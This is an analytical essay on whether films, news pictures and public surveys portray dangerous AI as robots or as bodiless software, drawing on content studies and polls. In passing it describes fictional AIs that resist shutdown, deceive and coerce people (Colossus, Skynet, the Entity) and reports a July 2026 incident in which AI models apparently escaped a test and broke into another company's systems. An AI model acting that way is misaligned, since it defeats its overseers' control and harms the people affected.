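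In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, and the two link up and use the missiles to make everyone obey. They foil a plot by one of the scientists who built Colossus, and order people to build a home for an even more powerful AI. Colossus doesn't need robots, because frightened people do the work. In a comment under its article on misaligned AI in fiction, AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, points out that the machines conspire in front of their makers, who don't realise it because the messages are too fast and the ideas too difficult for them to follow.

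The computer in *WarGames* (1983) is an unusually pure example of misalignment because it has no hostile feelings. A teenage hacker thinks he has broken into a games company and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. He has actually reached a military computer, which cannot tell the game from reality and tries to launch real missiles to win. It stops after playing noughts and crosses against itself and working out that neither side can win. The film came out a year before *The Terminator*, and President Reagan watched it soon after its release.

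*Eagle Eye* (2008) anticipates the argument that an AI could get people to act for it. A government computer phones strangers and threatens them into carrying out parts of an assassination plot they don't understand. The AI in *Her* (2013) also has no body, but it is hardly dangerous. Samantha, an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson, breaks a lonely man's heart. At one point she arranges for a young woman to stand in as her body, but the attempt fails.

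The two latest *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), put a bodiless AI called the Entity at the centre of an expensive action series. In the first, which President Biden watched, the Entity tricks the crew of a Russian submarine into firing at an enemy that does not exist, and the torpedo comes back and sinks them. It also imitates a colleague's voice over the radio to send the hero the wrong way. In the second, it takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another. For much of this it relies on people who serve it willingly, above all a killer called Gabriel, who also gives Tom Cruise's character a human opponent to fight on the roof of a train.

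### Skynet comes before the robots

Skynet belongs on the same list. According to the opening caption of *The Terminator*, the machines "rose from the ashes of the nuclear fire", so the war came before the robot army. Kyle Reese, the soldier who travels back to protect Sarah Connor, tells her that people had built a network of defence computers, connected it to everything and trusted it to run things. It became intelligent, decided that all humans were a threat, and started a nuclear war.

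The robots appear only after Skynet has destroyed most of civilisation. Automated factories build patrol machines to hunt the survivors, who end up in camps, where the machines keep some of them alive to load bodies. The robots that look human come later still. They are infiltrators built to get past the guards at the resistance's hiding places, who could easily spot an earlier model with rubber skin. AISafety.info reasonably calls android killers unlikely, but the film does give a reason for the human shape, which Skynet needs only to reach the remaining survivors.

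*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) tells the story in more detail. As Rojas recounts, the operators panic when Skynet becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires nuclear missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States. Like Colossus, Skynet has no body at this point. It needs access to the American missiles, which people had connected to it, and a correct guess about how a frightened government will respond.

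In the third film, *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), a virus is crippling computers everywhere, and a general gives Skynet control of the military's systems so that it can remove the virus. The virus turns out to be Skynet. The heroes hope to blow up its central computer, but there isn't one, because Skynet is software that has spread to millions of ordinary machines in offices and student bedrooms. Safety researchers could use this plot as a clear example of bodiless AI, although the film also features an armed robot.

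The films are less convincing about what happens after the war. They skip from the explosions to a world full of automated factories without explaining how the power stayed on. Skynet's motive is also vague. Avoiding being switched off is a good reason to attack the people at the controls, but it doesn't adequately explain decades of hunting survivors in the ruins. Viewers who conclude that Skynet simply hates people are inferring a motive that the films don't establish.

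### Why the robot is easier to remember

Yglesias's remark that most viewers remember an android who gets into fights is an impression, but it is probably right. The Terminator is named after the robot, and Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays it, is on the poster. Skynet never appears on screen in the first film. The audience learns about it from a short conversation between two chases, and a viewer who missed that conversation would not know how the war began but could still follow everything else.

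Plot summaries have the same imbalance. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used a program to group words that tend to occur together in the synopses of 113 films. The largest group comes mainly from the *Terminator* series, along with *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. Its typical words include "grab", "door", "gun", "truck" and "window". Words such as "computer", "president", "Soviet" and "military" are in a different group, which is associated with *Colossus* and *WarGames*. *The Terminator* also features a defence computer and a nuclear arsenal, as those two films do, but a detailed summary of it mostly describes people running away.

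Skynet has a face in the later sequels. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), it appears on a screen with Helena Bonham Carter's features and talks to one of the characters, and in *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Matt Smith plays it. This fits the Royal Society's third reason very well, because the writers used an actor when they wanted the network to have a conversation.

People can remember the robot best and still understand the story. A researcher could ask viewers of *The Terminator* who started the war. If most said a computer did, the film might have strengthened the association between dangerous AI and robots without teaching anyone that dangerous AI must be a robot.

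### Films of 2025 and 2026

Several recent films are about software getting a body. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the killer doll's body has been destroyed, but she survives as a program in her maker's house and bargains for a new body so that she can fight a military android. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), companies learn to bring programs into the real world as soldiers and vehicles, which crumble after 29 minutes. In both films, a body greatly increases what the software can do. This is about as close as recent films come to the idea that dangerous AI must be a robot, although M3GAN can already control a house full of gadgets without a body.

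*Companion* (2025) returns to the idea behind *Metropolis*. A man tampers with the settings of his robot girlfriend so that she will kill someone for him, and the robot is less to blame than he is. In *Mercy* (2026), a detective has 90 minutes to persuade an AI judge that he did not murder his wife, or the court will execute him. The danger comes from a government that has handed the decision to software, rather than from a robot, but the judge still has a human face, that of the actress Rebecca Ferguson.

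Counting *The Final Reckoning*, two of the five films have a bodiless main threat and three rely on bodies. Another critic could easily choose five films with a different balance, so a reliable answer needs a larger sample and a rule for choosing it.

### Counting the bodies

In 2021, a team of roboticists published one of the larger counts of screen robots. They found 108 different robots in 134 science-fiction films and series rated above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. Of these robots, 74 (about 69%) were humanoid, and 63 of the humanoids had metal parts. The sample included only titles with robots, so the count cannot show how common bodiless AI is on screen.

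The roboticists defined a robot loosely, as any artificial entity that could sense and act by means of technology. Their sample therefore included HAL, Samantha and VIKI, the central computer that takes control of the robots in *I, Robot* (2004). It left out Colossus and the computer in *WarGames*. The team chose films mainly for their current popularity, and fewer than 6% were from before 1980. Most of the robots they found weren't dangerous. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners.

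Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, cast a wider net. With the help of six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science-fiction writers, they chose 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. They scored each one on features such as how physical it was, how human it looked and how closely it was connected to a network. They then used a statistical method to put similar AIs together, and four types came out:

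- 46 were human-like, such as the robots in Asimov's *I, Robot*.
- 26 were buddies, usually vehicles or equipment that work alongside a person. HAL is one of these.
- 25 were infrastructure, closely connected to networks and often running facilities. Skynet is one of these.
- 18 were simple machines that do one job and learn little.

Human-like AIs were the largest type but made up only 40% of the total. All the infrastructure AIs date from 1970 or later, when writers had seen computers and telephone networks come together. The human-like AIs had the highest average score for friendliness, although the differences between types were small enough to be due to chance.

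This sample is a poor guide to films, because 93 of the 115 AIs first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Nearly half came from Japan, where, if the Royal Society is right, robots are more often friends. The experts also looked for variety and kept only the original when several AIs were alike, so a hundred films copying the Terminator would not have added to the total. The study shows the range of AIs that writers have imagined much better than it shows what audiences usually see.

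HAL's classification as a buddy complicates any count of film AIs with bodies. Osawa and colleagues scored buddies as almost as physical as the human-like type, because a buddy typically has the form of a car or an aircraft. HAL senses and acts through a spaceship. One could fairly call the ship HAL's body, in which case the best-known bodiless AI in film would count as embodied.

Peiro and colleagues come closer to comparing AI with a body to AI without one. They arranged their groups of words along two axes, from individual to system and from helping humanity to opposing it. The group dominated by the *Terminator* films, in which an individual opposes humanity, makes up 27% of the text that the program could classify. The group with *The Matrix* and *Eagle Eye* makes up 12%, and the group with *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *2001* makes up 8%. These shares can't be converted into numbers of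 films, because films with longer synopses count for more. An individual is also not quite the same as a body. Skynet is plainly a system, but its films are on the individual side because their synopses describe a chase.

The researcher Gabriel Recchia analysed a much larger collection, the subtitles of more than 100,000 films. According to the Royal Society, the analysis identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI. Recchia expands on this in a chapter of *AI Narratives*, a book on the history of such stories from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. HAL and the Terminator share the theme of control, but subtitles record what characters say, so they don't help much to distinguish a threatening computer from a threatening android.

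Noessel compared the lessons of films and television series from 1927 to 2018 with the demands in published manifestos on AI, such as Google's AI principles, to see how well the stories match experts' worries. In the main comparison, 22 of the experts' demands appeared on screen and 27 did not. The missing ones are largely about engineering, law and economics. For example, experts want AI systems to explain their decisions and governments to prepare for upheaval in the job market. Noessel's main complaint is therefore not that films have too few villains without bodies. Noessel suggests that filmmakers avoid the work of building AI well because it is slow and repetitive to watch.

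Noessel also ranked the shows. A show gained a point for a lesson that matched an expert demand and lost five for spreading a pointless myth. Noessel then multiplied the total by the critics' rating. *Person of Interest*, a television series about two rival surveillance AIs, came first, followed by *Alien*, *Colossus* and *2001*. *The Terminator* came eighth. The ranking mixes accuracy with quality, and Noessel helped to write one of the manifestos, so it is best read as an informed opinion. Going by Noessel's descriptions, three of the top ten have a dangerous computer and no androids, three have androids alone, and four have both. In *Alien*, for instance, the company uses the ship's computer and an android for the same evil purpose.

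Sorting films into embodied and bodiless would misclassify that last group. A better count would include every film in which an AI endangers people, whether or not it contains a robot. For each film, it would record what makes the decisions, what does the killing, and which of them the audience spends most time watching. In *The Terminator*, a computer network makes the decisions, missiles and then robots do the killing, and the audience mostly watches a robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. None of these studies counts films this way. They make it likely that a human-looking robot is the most common single form of AI in fiction, but they leave open whether most of the dangerous AIs in films have bodies. The stronger claim, that films show danger only in robots, has been false since at least 1968, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* showed HAL, a ship's computer, refusing to let an astronaut back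 in.

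## Do news media picture AI as robots?

In 2024 a critic named Mustaklem complained that articles about large language models, the software behind chatbots, carry pictures of robots, though nobody would illustrate an article about apples with a photograph of a pear. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues quote the remark in their April 2025 study, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, and check it by counting pictures in German newspapers, which few people who make the complaint have done.

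The pictures in news articles about AI are mostly stock images, which publishers license from a library. According to *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, these articles often show a humanoid robot, a mechanical arm shaking a person's hand, or letters and digits drifting across a blue background. Most of the articles are about finding patterns in data. Campaigners such as the AI Myths project and Better Images of AI say that these pictures hide the people who build AI and may encourage apocalyptic fears.

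### Why editors reach for a robot

Software is invisible, so a photographer covering a language model will find only servers or somebody typing to photograph. In a comment under *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, a former magazine editor who writes about AI admitted to having chosen inaccurate pictures, but said that writers have to rely on visual metaphors because an algorithm doesn't exist in the material world. Editors had the same trouble with nanotechnology, which deals with things too small to photograph. Krause (2024) recalls in *Robots and Code* that newspapers and magazines often illustrated it with futuristic scenes from science fiction.

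Picture libraries also make the robot an easy choice. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports that when its authors searched for "artificial intelligence" on Shutterstock, a large stock-image website, 11 of the first 20 results contained humanoids or robots. An editor could have picked one of the other nine, but many editors have little time to look.

Image generators were even more likely to picture AI as a robot. The same writers tested Stable Diffusion, then newly released, by generating 20 images from each of four written descriptions of AI. Over 90% of the images contained humanoids. When they asked for AI in healthcare, 19 of the 20 images had a humanoid and only one had anything to do with medicine. The program had learned partly from stock photographs, and sometimes reproduced their watermarks. When the writers asked for "machine learning" instead, the robots disappeared,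 although most of the new images were unusable. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so these figures describe an early tool. The writers' worry about a feedback loop still makes sense, because newspapers that publish generated images of robots add to the pictures that later programs learn from.

A stock image also has to bring its subject to mind at a glance, and a robot does this for AI better than most alternatives. A photograph of a server rack could also illustrate an article about online banking, email or electricity prices. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that composition, emotion and symbolism may matter more to picture editors than what an image literally shows. An editor who thinks this way might choose a robot even while knowing that a chatbot has no face.

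### Counting 818 pictures

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues searched six national German newspapers and magazines for articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle. The titles were *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Die Welt*, *Die Tageszeitung*, *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit*, which range politically from left to right. The search covered 2019, when the German government ran a year of public events about AI, and the year from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team found 589 illustrated articles with 818 images. Three trained coders recorded what each image showed, counting a scientist beside a robot as two objects.

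| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the images | 219 | 1,009 |
| People, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots, as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Computers, as a share of objects | 9% | 13% |
| Humanoids, as a share of robots | 80% | 97% |

People were by far the most common subject of the pictures, usually the people the article was about, such as scientists, managers and artists. Robots came second in 2019 but fell behind computers after the release of ChatGPT. The team suggests that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to think of AI as an ordinary computer program. That is plausible, and ChatGPT itself tied with computer chips as the most common computer subject in the later pictures. But we can't know from a count of pictures what the journalists were thinking, and they may simply have had a new product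 to show.

The robots that remained looked more human than before. Of the 67 robots in the later period, all but about two were humanoid. Factory arms, delivery robots and robot vacuum cleaners, which are far more common in real life, had almost disappeared from these pages.

The team also checked whether the robots matched the articles, and found fewer mismatches than critics would expect. Only 8% of the later articles on generative AI, which produces text or images, had a robot picture. Robots appeared most often with articles about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The team considers these pictures largely suitable because engineers often use the method to train robots. This is rather generous, since engineers also use it to train programs that play board games and to make chatbots more helpful, and a humanoid robot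 is as misleading above articles on those subjects as above any other article on software. In 2019 robots also appeared with articles on medical AI, but only two of those articles were about robots that assist in surgery.

Other robot pictures illustrated articles that didn't discuss any particular kind of AI, and there the robot was a symbol for AI as a whole. *AI in the German Media*, Lammar, Horst and Müller's analysis of four years of German newspaper reporting, draws a related distinction between "AI-in-particular" and "AI-in-general". A robot is probably most tempting to journalists writing about AI in general, because they have no particular system whose maker, users or screen they could show. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that robots served as a general symbol much less often in the later period.

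### What is 7% a share of?

The fall from 16% to 7% is real, but 7% makes robots sound rarer than they were. It is a share of objects, and most readers would want to know about pictures. The 668 later images contained 1,009 objects, about one and a half per image. If each of the 67 robots appeared in a different image, then

67 ÷ 668 ≈ 10% of the images had a robot in them.

Robots may have appeared with as many as 28% of illustrated AI articles in 2019 and 14% of the 464 in 2023. In 2019, 16% of the 219 objects pictured, or about 35, were robots, and they could have appeared in up to 23% of the images. The image and article percentages would be lower if some images had several robots.

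The number of robots rose from about 35 in 2019 to 67 in the later period, and the number of humanoids rose from about 28 to 65. Robots still made up a smaller share, because newspapers published so many more articles about AI. Later readers were more likely to come to picture AI as a robot if that depends on how often they see one, but less likely if the proportion matters more.

The critics are wrong about AI journalism as a whole, but they have a better case about pictures that try to show AI itself rather than people such as professors and chief executives. In German newspapers, such attempts made up 37% of the objects in 2019 and 23% in the later period, after ChatGPT's release. If all the robots belong to this group, they accounted for about 43% of it in 2019 and 29% later.

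### Studies that found more robots

Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019, which seems to contradict the German finding. They took the images from AItopics, a website that gathers news about AI.

The researchers used a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features, and another program to divide the pictures into ten groups with similar numbers. They then worked out what the pictures in each group had in common. They also identified three broader ways the pictures frame AI. Some make AI seem close to everyday life, some set people and machines side by side as friends or rivals, and some use dramatic colours or celebrities to provoke a reaction.

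This method can make robots the most common type of image even if most images have no robot. With ten groups, the largest needs to contain only a little over a tenth of the pictures. Robots also look alike, especially the white humanoids on blue backgrounds that stock libraries favour, so a computer can easily group them. People appear in laboratories, on stages and in offices, so a computer might split them among several groups, whereas the German coders counted people the same way in every setting.

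A study by Kong, presented in 2019, looked at news photographs about AI in the *New York Times* and *China Daily*. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues' summary, people appeared in 72% of the *New York Times* images and 85% of those in *China Daily*. When the newspapers pictured an AI application, they typically showed a humanoid robot. The pictures gave a fairly positive impression of AI, so the robots were presumably not shown as threatening.

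Kong's study and the German one agree better than their headline figures suggest. Both found that newspapers mostly show people, and that a robot is a common choice when they try to show AI itself. Kong's figures for people look much higher, but Kong counted images, while the German figure of 45% is a share of objects. If each person in the later German sample appeared in a different image, people would be in up to 68% of the images, which is close to the *New York Times* figure.

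The trends do not necessarily conflict either. Zhai and colleagues' data end in 2019, the year the German comparison begins. Pictures of robots may have become more common until about 2019, then less common once newspapers could show a chatbot that millions of people had used. Nobody has followed the same publications through the whole period, so this is only a guess. The kind of publication probably matters too. A website that collects news about AI may include many technology sites, which probably rely more on stock images than a national newspaper with its own photographers does.

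The German result also comes from an unusually serious group of newspapers. The team looked at tabloids too but found few illustrated articles about AI in them. They warn against applying the figures to other countries or other kinds of media. Someone who gets most of their news from social media may see very different pictures.

### When the article is about danger

The newspaper pictures that matter most to the belief that dangerous AI must be a robot are those in articles about danger. A picture of a humanoid robot serving coffee may encourage people to associate AI with robots, but it gives them little idea of what to fear. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that, in both periods, about a fifth of the German pictures belonged to articles that emphasised the risks of AI. They counted robots separately, so their totals do not show how many of those pictures contained one.

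Roughly 140 of the later images went with articles about risk, but the totals don't show how many of these included a robot. If robots were spread evenly, about 14 would have had one. If newspapers had used all 67 robot images in articles about risk, nearly half would have. The true number could be anywhere in between, or lower than 14 if editors preferred robots for cheerful articles about progress.

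Krause's case study examined how selected articles in serious German media illustrated the risks of AI between January and September 2024. Krause observes that the visual clichés of science fiction, such as robots, androids and computer code, appear particularly in reporting on the dangers AI poses to society and humanity. This is consistent with the suspicion that a count across all articles understates how common robots are in alarming ones. But a case study can't give a percentage for German news in general, and Krause's observation covers images of code as well as robots.

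The cover of *Der Spiegel*'s tenth issue of 2026 clearly pictured AI as a robot. Under the title "Deadly Intelligence", it showed an AI-generated picture of a head that was half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red one. *Der Spiegel* is one of the six titles in the German study, so its editors had not stopped using robot pictures altogether. One cover can't overturn a count of hundreds of pictures, but it probably had more influence than most of them, because people who never open the magazine may still see it at a newsagent's. The count gives a cover the same weight as a small portrait on page 60.

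HIIG's *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), a blog post from a Berlin institute that researches the internet and society, criticises both the cover and the article, which it says combines very different things: language models that people have misused for cyberattacks, drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots. All but the language models have bodies, so putting a machine on the cover had some basis, although none of them looks like the cover's man with half his face missing. The cover alone gives readers no reason to suspect that part of the danger is software.

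The blog post argues that "only what looks like an agent can be feared like one". If so, replacing pictures of robots with pictures of software might make people less worried about AI in general, including the kinds that have no body. The post does not test this claim. Invisible technology is hard to illustrate in the post too, where the picture at the top shows an erupting volcano.

### Terminator Syndrome

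Many critics think AI journalism as a whole is too gloomy. Two researchers interested in digital health gave the name Terminator Syndrome to the belief that negative news coverage of AI, and especially its supposed use of pictures from *The Terminator*, is to blame for public worry. The people with the syndrome are the experts who blame the press, not the public. The researchers worried that scientists who believed this would avoid talking to journalists, and that public discussion of AI would suffer.

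To test the claim that news coverage of AI was negative, researchers analysed articles published between 1956, when AI got its name, and 2018. They used a Google sentiment analysis program, which judges from a text's wording whether its tone is positive or negative. The results did not support the claim.

This result is useful evidence against the view that journalists have spent sixty years frightening the public about AI. It is a poor test of whether they picture AI as robots, because an article's tone doesn't show what form the AI takes. An article about a robot helping a surgeon save a patient would count as positive, while one about a bank's software unfairly refusing loans would count as negative. The program also analyzed only text, so a picture of the Terminator above a cheerful article about speech recognition would not have affected the result. An average over so many years can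 hide a small number of very frightening articles, which readers might remember best.

An automated analysis of 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021, found that reporting on AI became more critical over time. The researchers read 180 articles to list the main risks, then searched the rest for surveillance, biased data, cyberwar and cybercrime, and false information. Software can cause all four without a robot. The search could not have detected a fear of robots, because it was not on the list, but the researchers evidently saw no reason to include it after reading the 180 articles.

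### Which risks do the articles describe?

In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (2022), Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski analysed the topics of German articles about AI rather than the pictures. They found that newspapers mostly wrote about something other than killer robots. The later count of images complements this finding, since most of the pictures showed something else too.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked specifically at harm. They collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that described effects of AI and summarise the harmful ones, which produced 36,793 descriptions of harm from 12,385 articles. The model then sorted the descriptions into seven categories of risk,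 and its choices closely matched the researchers' own for a sample of 300.

The four categories below were generally the most common. An article could describe several risks, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Share of articles describing | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
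| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

The category of social, economic and environmental harm includes growing inequality, and malicious use includes cyberattacks, disinformation and the manipulation of particular people. The researchers also mention mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a facial recognition tool whose false match led police to wrongfully arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. None of these examples resembles *The Terminator*. Woodruff's arrest shows how AI without a body can physically affect somebody, and a newspaper reader would have read about it as ordinary news.

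Another category covered failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems themselves, where one would expect to find most of the stories about machines escaping human control. Its highest shares were 21.4% of articles in Israel and 20.0% in the United States. American publications on the left tended to describe weaknesses in existing systems, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while those on the right wrote more about catastrophe, including the loss of control over civilisation and the end of humanity. The stories about catastrophe are closer to the plots of films, but they don't have to involve androids.

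The same team compared a larger group of countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries and grouped the harms into six categories. Existential risk, the subject of most Terminator comparisons, ranked fifth, after harm to society, legal and rights issues, harmful content and effects on thinking, and ahead of damage to the environment.

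The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because they cover the same months, draw on the same news database and include only articles in English. Paywalls kept the team from collecting most of the articles they had found, so free websites are probably overrepresented. Both studies end in October 2024, well before the AI break-ins of 2026 gave journalists new reasons to write about loss of control.

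Neither study recorded whether the AI in each article had a body. Few studies of the news do, because researchers have mostly studied whether coverage is hopeful or fearful. Snurb (2026), in *German News Coverage of Communicative AI*, describes a recent example, a conference paper in which Matthias Kast and Martin Bürger examined how about 3,800 German articles presented AI as a threat or as progress. A proper test of the complaint about robots would record, for each article about harm, whether the harmful system was a robot or a program and what the picture showed. An article about a fraudulent chatbot with a picture of a robot at the top would support the critics, but one about a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian would not, even if the picture showed the car.

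### Skynet Day

In July 2026 journalists reported a dangerous act by AI without a body, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) opened by calling it a development once seen only in science fiction. Three days later Kellman and Bahr, also writing for the Associated Press, reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, the day the news spread around the world. They don't say how many people used the phrase, so it may have been more popular with headline writers than with the public.

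Journalists do not automatically illustrate dangerous AI with robots. Four outlets used other pictures for this story, even though it was named after the villain of *The Terminator*. Fortune published it as *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), with a photograph of Cameron, the film's director, at an anniversary screening. The *Brandon Sun*, a Canadian newspaper, showed the OpenAI logo on a phone. Associated Press' *Skynet Day* (2026) showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, arriving at a court. The German broadcaster DW also used the OpenAI logo for the report by Fatimah.

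Four pictures are too few for a content analysis, and other publications may well have used a red-eyed skull. Still, these four look much like the pictures in the German study, which mostly showed the people in the story. Editors covering the break-in could show a company and some famous executives, but an article about what AI might do in 2035 has neither. This may be why *Der Spiegel* put a robot on the cover of a warning about the future, while these publications illustrated a real incident with logos and portraits.

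The words in news coverage are harder to judge. Kellman and Bahr compare software that got out of a test and broke into another company to Skynet, which they describe as a self-aware military computer network. The comparison depends on that description, because nothing in the incident corresponds to a robot assassin. They also mention the alien queen who learns to use a lift in *Aliens* and the dinosaurs that open a door in *Jurassic Park*. These creatures have impressive bodies, but the comparison is about learning to do something their keepers had not expected.

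But robots soon reappear when Kellman and Bahr summarise the films. They write that Skynet sends an army of human-looking cyborgs back in time, and they quote an explanation of Skynet that Schwarzenegger's robot gives in the second film. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) moves between robots and a network even faster. The line under its headline says that Schwarzenegger's role coloured our perception of AI, while its first sentence says that AI has long been synonymous with Skynet, an "autonomous machine network". Skynet is hard to explain to people who haven't seen the films without mentioning the robots, because most of the scenes are about them.

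Some writers seem to use the names "Skynet" and "Terminator" differently. A Reddit user who learned about Lavender, the Israeli software that ranks people as possible targets, joked that Skynet had arrived and had a pleasant name. Lavender has no body, so the joke works only if Skynet is a system that makes decisions. General Selva, by contrast, compared an autonomous weapon to a Terminator. He used "Terminator conundrum" for the wider problem that such machines could arrive before people had agreed on rules for them. Two examples don't establish a general habit, but they suggest that "Skynet" is the better choice for a journalist who wants readers to think of software.

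News outlets continued to discuss AI films after July, as NPR did in its September history of killer AI in films. Lists of such films usually mix AI with and without a body. ABC News' *AI might be watching you*, for example, includes a 2021 animated film in which an AI on a phone starts to take over the world and a family has to fight its robots. In both that film and *The Terminator*, software commands the robots that chase people.

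A journalist can therefore write "Skynet" and mean a network, while a reader pictures a metal skull with red eyes. Researchers could ask people who had read about Skynet Day what broke into Hugging Face. This would be a better test than counting words and pictures, which would not show how often readers imagine a robot. If the readers said it was a computer program, the comparison would not have misled them, whatever they had pictured.

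## Do people think AI is dangerous only as a robot?

Many polls ask about AI, but none appears to have asked people directly whether it could do serious harm without a robot body. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 1,872 survey questions from 2014 to 2023, most of them about AI in general. Evidence of how many people think dangerous AI must be a robot therefore has to come from what people picture, what they fear, and how they explain not being afraid.

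### What people pictured before ChatGPT

Some of the best evidence from before ChatGPT comes from a British survey reported in *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal. The survey covered 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The researchers asked how people would describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered in their own words. In 42% of the answers, people described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which the researchers counted as a plausible definition. In 156 answers, or 25%, people mentioned robots.

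The paper's summary goes further and states that 25% thought AI meant robots. That is probably too high, because someone who defined AI as computers and robots that learn would have mentioned robots without thinking that every AI is one. But 25% may be too low as a measure of how many people associate AI with robots, since someone can describe AI as computers while picturing a robot.

Only 14 of the 622 people mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator*, two named *Star Trek*, and six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him, perhaps because its title contains the exact words of the question. These numbers show that few people thought of the Terminator as a good way to explain AI to a friend. Films may still have influenced them, since people often forget where they got an idea.

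*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Many described AI as computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Nigerian respondent called it an "extremely calculative robot".

The researchers also asked what feelings AI brought to mind, and classed 24.4% of the answers as futuristic. This group includes people who mentioned robots, aliens or Skynet, but also anyone who simply called AI advanced, so we can't tell from it how many thought of a robot. Futuristic answers were most common in South Korea, at 38%, where only 14% of people gave worried ones. In the United States, 19% of answers were futuristic and 30% were worried. People can evidently think of robots without being frightened. One person in South Korea, which has more industrial robots for its size than any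 other country, described AI as a robot that makes life more convenient.

### What chatbots changed

From late 2022, millions of people could use ChatGPT, an AI that plainly had no body. One might expect them to have stopped thinking of AI as a robot.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. According to its report *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), about three in ten named chatbots, and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Roughly as many thought of AI-generated images and videos, or of language models. The robots and science fiction group includes people who mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the AI is a ship's computer, so slightly fewer than one in ten may have had a robot in mind.

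The results in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) are less clear-cut. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked about 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and to give a reason. They removed answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20 types.

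The most common types of metaphor were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Robots made up 8%, or 886 metaphors. The researchers did not count the Terminator and other film robots separately from this type, so the share who named a film character must be smaller than 8%.

During the study, people became more likely to compare AI to a robot, a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. Chatbots therefore don't seem to have stopped people from thinking of AI as a robot, at least in the first two years. Perhaps people use "robot" as a handy word for a machine that talks like a person. One participant compared AI to a robot because it "processes information but has no feelings", which would also be a fair description of ChatGPT.

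Most of these robots weren't villains. The researchers scored every metaphor for competence and for warmth, which they measured by how close the metaphor's meaning was to words such as "friendly". On average, the robot metaphors were both warm and competent. The only type with a cold average was the thief, which 57 people chose, mostly because they thought AI stole the work of writers and artists.

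### What children draw

Children are a useful group to study because many have heard of AI without learning much about it. For *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Mertala and Fagerlund surveyed 195 pupils in spring 2021, before ChatGPT was released, taking care not to suggest answers. Thirty-five pupils (18%) described AI as something like a person. One wrote that some kinds of robots could be AI and that they were a distinct form of life. Another ten pupils described human thinking, with no technology involved.

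Seeing AI as a person is not quite the same as seeing it as a robot. For example, a child who thinks Apple's voice assistant, Siri, has feelings is mistaken about software. The pupils also didn't hold their ideas very firmly, since only 18% said they knew the subject well.

For *What Do Children Think About AI?*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher visited seven primary schools in Cyprus between November 2023 and April 2024 and asked 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 to define AI, draw it, and pick it out from eight pictures. Robots were the most common subject of both the definitions and the drawings, and most of the drawn robots looked human. One child wrote that "AI is a robot and knows many things and it is bad". But 58 children drew devices such as phones and laptops, and 31 drew the logos of apps such as TikTok.

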